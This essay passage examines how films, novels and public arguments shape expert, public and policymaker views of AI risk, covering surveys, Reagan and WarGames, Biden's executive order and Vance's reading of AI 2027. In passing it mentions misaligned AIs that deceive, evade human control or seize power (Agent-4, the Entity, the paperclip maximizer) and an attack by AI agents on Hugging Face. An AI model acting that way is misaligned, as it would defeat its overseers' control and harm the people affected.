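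*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) reports a German survey of 1,100 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts on how likely various developments were within ten years. The experts generally rated the developments as more likely, but the public gave higher ratings to "AI will destroy humanity" and to people losing control of AI. Films may have contributed to this, but respondents were not asked where their expectations came from. The comparison is rough and doesn't settle which group is right, since academics who work on AI have no proven record of predicting catastrophes.

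### A reference rather than a forecast

Scientists blamed fiction for public fears long before chatbots. Hughes and Kitzinger (2008), in *Science fiction fears*, tested this claim using 20 discussion groups in England and Wales, in which 133 people talked about genetically modified (GM) crops, cloning and nanotechnology. The groups named more than 40 books and films, mainly as shorthand or illustration. Some people used them to mock a fear, as when one woman laughed at "Franken foods" and the idea of monster carrots chasing people down the street.

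When people wanted to show that a fear was reasonable, they cited real events. They mentioned "mad cow" disease and thalidomide, a drug that caused birth defects, and they took the invasion of Iraq as proof that governments keep secrets. They believed fiction's promises more readily than its threats. Several pointed out that *Star Trek* had flip phones before anybody could buy one, while they treated swarms of tiny killer robots as a joke.

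Of the three technologies, people connected nanotechnology most closely with science fiction, but it worried them least. GM crops worried them most, although hardly anyone could name a story about them. People disliked GM food because they would have to eat it, large companies profited from it, and nobody had asked the public. Three technologies are too few to show that fiction has no effect on fear, since they differ in many other ways. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that people fear a technology because they have seen it in a film.

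Fiction mattered more when people had nothing else to go on. One group had never heard of stem cell research and drew its idea of cloning entirely from films. They believed that a clone would be the same age as the original and think the same thoughts. They asked for an explanation and concluded that the films had misled them. The students interviewed in Budapest before ChatGPT's release were in much the same position with AI.

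People also say things in a group to appear sensible, as Hughes and Kitzinger acknowledge, and few adults want to admit that a film frightened them. This evidence is therefore stronger on how people use stories in conversation than on how the stories have affected them.

### Making the argument directly

On 11 March 2026, Soares spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for 35 minutes, raising objections collected beforehand, and the audience asked questions for another 13. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers that 89 people gave before and after the event. The main question was how likely future AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies proceed largely unimpeded.

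The average answer rose by about 6 points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. The median rose from about 50 per cent to about 70, but this overstates the change. People chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60 or 60–80 per cent, so the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Twenty-nine people moved up, six moved down and 54 gave the same answer.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and nobody raised it. Ten people are too few to show that experts are harder to persuade, but an argument unsurprisingly has more effect on people who haven't already heard it.

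The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and its initial answer of 50 per cent was ten times the median that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. About 180 people came, and half of them are missing from the comparison, possibly including some who left unconvinced. There was no control audience at a different talk, and nobody asked the attendees again later. One of the two people who analysed the answers had also given the talk.

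An hour of argument appears to have changed minds more than films did in the experiments on viewers, but the comparison is loose because those experiments used different questions. The Harvard survey also does not include the reasons for people's answers, so someone who arrived expecting a robot revolt and left expecting one more strongly would count as persuaded, even if they had missed Soares's point that a machine could kill people without being hostile.

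Some critics think warnings like Soares's do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI already causes. One academic whom Chubb and colleagues interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that Bostrom's "wonderful stories" make superintelligence easy to talk about, but that this doesn't show where the greatest risk lies.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) used three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain to test whether warnings of AI catastrophe reduce concern about present harms. Participants read news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, or they read nothing. In the first and third experiments, the headlines about catastrophe raised people's belief that AI could cause one by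 about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Those headlines did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people rated as more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read.

One result did point towards distraction: in the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. The headlines therefore probably don't make individual readers worry less about bias or jobs. The critics could still be right about public debate, because newspapers and parliaments have limited time and must choose between the two concerns, even if a reader can hold both.

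When Hoes announced the results online, she wrote that people put current threats ahead of "sci-fi doom". *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, accepts the finding but calls the phrase totally inappropriate. The objection is fair, because participants read versions of real news headlines and no fiction. The phrase could also lead people to dismiss a danger because it resembles a film, a reaction that Vicsek and Pinter worry about.

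Convincing people that a danger is greater doesn't mean they will act on it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have not produced lasting public action because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate how fast exponential growth adds up, and can't see how the story involves them. In their view, concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. This is compatible with the Harvard result, where 93 per cent of the people in the comparison already agreed, before Soares spoke, that preventing extinction from AI should be a global priority.

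### The dangers people name

Change Research's *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026) reports a February 2026 poll of 1,741 American voters, who described in their own words how they expected AI to change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or wealth concentrating among AI's owners. The next most common worry was fakes and misinformation, followed by people losing the ability to think for themselves. Dozens mentioned the water and electricity that data centres use. The themes the pollsters list do not include machines taking over.

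The five-year limit may have kept such answers out, since the Budapest students put their robot wars a century or more away. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (2025) also draws on answers in people's own words, from a survey of 5,023 adults in June 2025. Pew's *Americans on the risks, benefits of AI* (2025) reports that 57 per cent rated the risks to society as high and 25 per cent rated the benefits as high. Pew also reports that 18 per cent of those who rated the risks as high gave damage to accurate information as their main reason. But Eileen Yam of Pew told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that a "notable share" of the written answers mentioned *The Terminator* or *2001*. She gave no figure in that remark, and people who name a film may only be using it as shorthand.

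Answers depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions a danger first. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the US are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports that 71 per cent of Americans said in June 2026 that AI would mean fewer jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 per cent in 2024. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar figure, seven in ten. Yet only about one voter in five raised the subject unprompted in the Change Research poll. Asking directly about extinction should likewise lead many more people to express concern than would have raised it themselves.

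None of the main worries in the February poll closely resembles the problem of a misaligned goal. When a company replaces its staff with software, or a swindler makes a fake video, the AI does what its user wants and other people suffer. People seem to find it easy to imagine a machine that rebels or one that serves the wrong people, but not one that does something even its owner never wanted.

A few answers come close to describing an indifferent machine. One French respondent told Kelley's team in 2019 that AI could be dangerous if people used it badly because "it has no conscience or ethics". A Brazilian mentioned the Boeing 737 Max, two of which crashed after their software, acting on false readings from a faulty sensor, kept pushing the nose down. The software had no intent to harm the passengers, but it failed because of false information rather than a bad goal.

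Popular films contain such machines too, but viewers may remember other parts of the story. In the 2008 animated film WALL-E, people have left a polluted earth for a spaceship where machines do all the work. The ship's autopilot tries to stop them going home because it is still following a centuries-old order that no longer makes sense. A Budapest student mentioned only the idleness, fearing that robots would do everything for us and leave us sitting at home "like in WALL-E".

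## What fiction has done to policymakers

Officials see the same films as the public, and a few can order studies in response. Journalists have credited one Hollywood film with prompting the first American directive on computer security and another with prompting an executive order on AI. To show that a story influenced policy, we need evidence that an official saw or read it, then acted differently, and probably would not have done so otherwise. Exposure is usually easy to establish because aides often talk about what presidents watch. It is much harder to show what would have happened without the film. Dozens of people spend months writing a policy, so a film the president watches during that time can look like the cause even if it had little effect.

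The famous cases are also a biased sample, because a president who questions a general about a film makes a good anecdote, while nobody writes about an official who watched the same film and did nothing in response. Counting how often politicians mention films in debates on AI would give a fairer sample, but it would mostly measure how often they use a title as shorthand, as the Budapest students did.

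### Reagan and *WarGames*

The journalist Fred Kaplan (2016), in *‘WarGames’ and Cybersecurity’s Debt to a Hollywood Hack*, reconstructed the best-known case from interviews and documents in the Reagan Library. Ronald Reagan watched *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983, the day after it opened. According to MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity*, Lawrence Lasker, one of the film's writers, had arranged the screening through Nancy Reagan, because the Reagans used to come to his parents' dinner parties. The following Wednesday, Reagan met his advisers and 16 members of Congress to discuss nuclear arms talks. He described the plot in detail and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Could something like this really happen?" A week later, Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think".

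Vessey could answer so quickly because specialists had worried about the problem for years. In 1967 Willis Ware, an engineer at the RAND Corporation think tank, had warned that anyone with the right skills could break into a shared computer network. When Lasker and his co-writer asked Ware whether a teenager could dial into a military computer, he said that officers sometimes left a line open to work from home. Vessey's staff passed Reagan's question to Donald Latham, a Pentagon official and a friend of Ware's. Latham had worked for the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, and knew that the agency had long been hacking into Soviet and Chinese systems. Reagan therefore heard Ware's warning first through a film that Ware had advised on, and then from Ware's friend.

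In Kaplan's account, the question set off memos and studies that led to a presidential directive 15 months later. Declassified papers document some of the steps. They include an early draft, *National Policy on Telecommunications/Automated Information Systems Security* (1983), with a CIA cover note, and an internal CIA memo (1984).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 1967 | Ware warns about shared networks |
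| 1977 | The White House issues a directive on protecting telecommunications |
| 8 June 1983 | Reagan asks Vessey his question |
| 29 August 1983 | A group of officials meets to rewrite the 1977 directive |
| 6 September 1983 | The group receives a draft that also covers computers |
| By early February 1984 | The CIA gets computers taken out, and the NSA writes a new draft that seems to put them back |
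| 17 September 1984 | Reagan signs the new directive, which covers computers |

The dates support Kaplan, since the group first met less than three months after Reagan's question. But the CIA's cover note doesn't mention the film, and the officials may have had another reason to rewrite the old directive. The new draft gave the NSA a much larger role, which the note describes as controversial, and the NSA kept pressing for computers after the CIA had objected. The NSA probably would have wanted such a directive even if Reagan hadn't seen the film.

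Ware's warning, however, had been available for 16 years without leading to anything like this. Most likely, the film put an old concern in front of the one person who could make several agencies deal with it, and they acted sooner than they would have otherwise. The evidence for every later case is weaker.

However, Reagan's question led to work only on break-ins like the teenager's, not on the danger of a computer that mistakes a game for a war. The resulting directive, the White House's *National Policy on Telecommunications and Automated Information Systems Security* (1984), deals with interception and unauthorized access by foreign powers, terrorists and criminals. Apart from a passage that the government has withheld, nothing in it concerns how much a computer should decide for itself. David Scott Lewis, a hacker who advised the writers, told MEL Magazine that the military put more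 people "in the loop" after Reagan saw the film, but the directive contains no such rule. The Pentagon had experts on break-ins who had been waiting for somebody to ask, but it probably had no comparable experts who worried about a computer's goals.

Some writers also credit films with Reagan's wish to reduce the danger of nuclear war. *The Rise of the Futurists*, a Brookings Institution paper by the political scientists Montgomery and Nelson (2020), traces it partly to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack. It also mentions a Pentagon briefing on war plans and Reagan's reading of the Bible. Mark Weinberg, a press aide who watched *WarGames* with the Reagans, says this is "just not true", because Reagan had formed his opinions long before. Neither side has drafts and dates to support its claim, as Kaplan does.

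Congressional committees also saw clips from *WarGames* while they considered the first federal laws against hacking, Kevin Bankston, a technology lawyer, told MEL. Those laws led to the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, which is still the main federal law on the subject. Congress also undid part of the directive. According to Kaplan, Reagan had put the NSA in charge of securing every computer in the country, and Representative Jack Brooks of Texas, who didn't want a spy agency in that role, got a law passed to override it. The directive is milder than Kaplan suggests, since it only told the government to "encourage, advise, and, where appropriate, assist" private companies. But officials did use it in October 1986, when the Systems Security Steering Group's *National Policy on Protection of Sensitive, but Unclassified Information* (1986) applied it to unclassified government information.

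### Biden and *Mission: Impossible*

President Biden signed a long executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Boak and O'Brien (2023), in the Associated Press story *Biden signing new AI order*, report that he had watched *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning Part One*, the first of the two films about the Entity, one weekend at Camp David. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, who watched it with him, said that if Biden hadn't already been concerned about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about".

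Reed was half joking, and his remark implies that Biden was already worried. Two days later, Fortune published *The White House just revealed a key factor driving Biden's new order* (Hagy and Jones, 2023), whose headline presented the film as that factor. Further down, Hagy and Jones write that the order was months in the making and that it is unclear when Biden saw the film.

Biden met campaigners in San Francisco in June, before the film opened on 12 July, and told them to take as long as they needed. His science advisers discussed AI at two meetings, and so did his cabinet. He had also seen fake pictures of himself and his dog, and had heard software imitate a person's voice from three seconds of speech.

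Most of Biden's 2023 executive order on AI has little to do with the Entity, the rogue AI in that year's Mission: Impossible film. The order required leading developers to share their safety test results with the government, directed the Commerce Department to write guidance on labelling AI-generated content, and covered privacy, civil rights and workers. Its definition of the most powerful models did mention the ability to evade human control through deception. But leading AI researchers and company heads had publicly warned of human extinction from AI that May, so Biden's staff did not need the film to know about the risk.

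The film is slightly more likely to have influenced the rules on labelling, since the Entity imitates a friend's voice to send the hero the wrong way. But Boak and O'Brien link those rules to Biden's concern about false images and sounds, which the demonstrations had already raised. There is good evidence that Biden saw the film, but no evidence that the order would have been different if he hadn't. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

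### Vance and *AI 2027*

Vice President JD Vance is the most senior official known to have read *AI 2027*. In May 2025, the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat spoke to its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Douthat's opening questions included "When will Skynet be fully operational?" In *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies* (2025), released six days later, Vance told Douthat he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on".

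Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, because China might continue and leave everyone "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." This was somewhat encouraging for Kokotajlo's team, since Vance treated a pause as at least conceivable. But in the race ending of AI 2027, the committee has the same fear when it decides to keep using Agent-4. Vance may have remembered the story's Chinese rival but not its misaligned AI. He could also have given that answer without reading the story, because Washington had treated new technology as a contest with China for about a decade.

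Nothing Vance has done since suggests that the story made him keener to slow AI development. In September 2026, President Trump dismissed worries about AI (Global News, 2026, *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*). Vance called the AI companies' requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" (Sunil, 2026, *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development*). Two weeks later, the White House announced an executive order on superintelligence and an accord with the industry, and Vance praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*).

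Vance has used fiction in these arguments himself. Times of Oman's *Don’t build 'Frankenstein' and then ask for government regulation* (2026) reports his criticism of companies that ask for global rules while building more advanced systems. Mary Shelley's novel is about a man who makes a creature and abandons it, so Vance's comparison reasonably puts the blame on the companies. It would also support stopping them, which Vance does not want to do.

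IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) reports that Vance dismissed fears of an AI that takes control of nuclear weapons and unleashes killer robots. He could be right about that and still be wrong about the danger in general, since Agent-4, an AI in the scenario *AI 2027*, is dangerous without killer robots. In the same remarks, Vance warned that the most powerful models already pose serious cybersecurity risks, a concern much closer to the plot of *AI 2027* than Skynet is.

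*AI 2027* has also lost its authors some goodwill in the White House. Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, writes that Sriram Krishnan, a senior adviser on AI policy, was angry when they moved their dates later. Marcus, a long-standing critic of AI forecasts, had objected from the start that people were taking a work of fiction too seriously. The authors have since moved their dates earlier again, but an official who felt misled may not be following the updates.

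### "Killer robots" at the United Nations

Campaigners against autonomous weapons deliberately took their name from popular fiction. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of pressure groups, began in 2013, and governments started discussing the weapons at the UN in Geneva the following year. The official term there, "lethal autonomous weapons systems", is less likely to attract public support. Newspapers followed the campaigners' lead, and according to Good Authority, articles about a possible treaty carried pictures of machines from the *Terminator* films.

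Opponents of a ban call this scaremongering. The writer Ed Finn made a milder complaint in the New York Times, that stories about killer robots are "a dangerous way to think about A.I." because they influence how people decide such systems should work. Both complaints assume that the stories sway people, but Young and Carpenter's survey found no sign that the label "killer robots" did. Montgomery and Nelson note that both sides use fiction in the debate. One side asks "What about the Matrix?" and the other replies that science fiction isn't worth thinking about, which lets both avoid discussing the actual weapon.

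*Slaughterbots*, which campaigners showed at the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons in November 2017, suits their case better than *The Terminator* because its drones obey the people who launch them. The talks were three years old by then, so the film can't have started them. To show that it changed them, someone would need to find a government that altered its position after its diplomats watched the film, and diplomats usually take instructions from ministers who weren't in the room. The talks had produced no treaty by the end of 2024, but that is weak evidence against the film's influence because they work by consensus, and a few countries that want the weapons can block an agreement however strongly the others feel.

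### Planning with invented futures

Governments also commission fiction. Defence planners use invented scenarios, war games and sometimes science fiction stories to think about new weapons, a practice that Montgomery and Nelson call "futurethink". Its appeal grew after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which an official commission blamed partly on a "failure of imagination". American agencies had received warnings that terrorists might use aircraft as weapons, but did not act because they thought the plot highly unlikely. People tend to treat a small probability as zero and prepare nothing. Scenarios counter this by having planners work out what would follow if the event did happen.

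*Dark Winter*, a 2001 exercise about a smallpox attack, showed that hospitals couldn't take in a sudden rush of patients, that state and federal authorities came into conflict, and that officials had few policies to choose from. Planners could use these lessons in many epidemics, so it didn't matter much that a smallpox attack was improbable.

Films can do something similar for subjects that officials find embarrassing. David Kirby, who studies scientists' work on films, told MEL Magazine that the advisers on *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* wanted to reduce the "giggle factor" around asteroid strikes. He says that people took the danger more seriously afterwards and that there were public hearings about it. He calls this the "WarGames Effect". If Kelsey Piper is right, films about hateful robots did the opposite for AI. This may be because a film asteroid behaves much like a real one, since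 it has no motive for a screenwriter to change.

Montgomery and Nelson nevertheless think that scenarios often mislead planners. People judge everything else by one story, and a frightening story makes them forget to ask how likely it is. Montgomery and Nelson cite the psychologist Nancy Kanwisher's finding that 90 per cent of RAND's nuclear war scenarios in 1960 assumed a surprise attack on the United States, although such an attack was very unlikely. Planning for surprise encouraged the military to keep missiles ready for immediate launch, which made an accidental war more likely.

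Another example is the "one percent doctrine", under which the US government treated a 1 per cent chance of a serious threat as a certainty. An official who did this for a hundred separate threats would prepare for a hundred disasters when, on average,

100 × 0.01 = 1

would occur. Montgomery and Nelson blame this way of thinking for the alarm about Iraq's weapons. They also mention that President Clinton spent more on defence against biological weapons after reading *The Cobra Event*, a novel with a biologically implausible premise. Clinton read the book and the spending rose, but they don't show that he would have spent less without it.

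Montgomery and Nelson use the paperclip maximizer as their AI example, but they misdescribe it. They describe an AI that exterminates humanity "in a war over resource control", call this "extraordinarily implausible", and complain that it distracts people from likelier dangers, such as an AI that deliberately seizes power. But the paperclip maximizer does deliberately seize power, as a means to its goal, and it doesn't need to fight a war. Montgomery and Nelson cite a 2018 article about the example rather than Bostrom. Their advice makes sense for the version they describe, but it steers officials away from an argument about AI seizing power, a danger they want officials to consider.

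One of the rules they recommend for writing better scenarios is to change as little about the present as possible, without assuming sudden breakthroughs or forms of machine learning that don't yet exist. The rule protects planners from nonsense, but it works badly when a technology is changing fast. In 2020 it would have excluded a story about an attack like the one OpenAI's agents made on Hugging Face in July 2026.

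Another rule is to discuss ideas from fiction openly so that they don't influence decisions unnoticed. Reagan did this when he told the room which film he had in mind and asked whether it could happen, and a specialist worked out the answer. Someone who wants to know whether AI could escape control could usefully do the same, as long as they ask a broader question than whether an AI like Skynet will launch nuclear missiles.

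Kokotajlo's team has written another long scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which assumes that the government follows the team's advice. Kokotajlo told a podcast by Lawfare, a site about national security law, that the scenario "is not a prediction, it's a recommendation".
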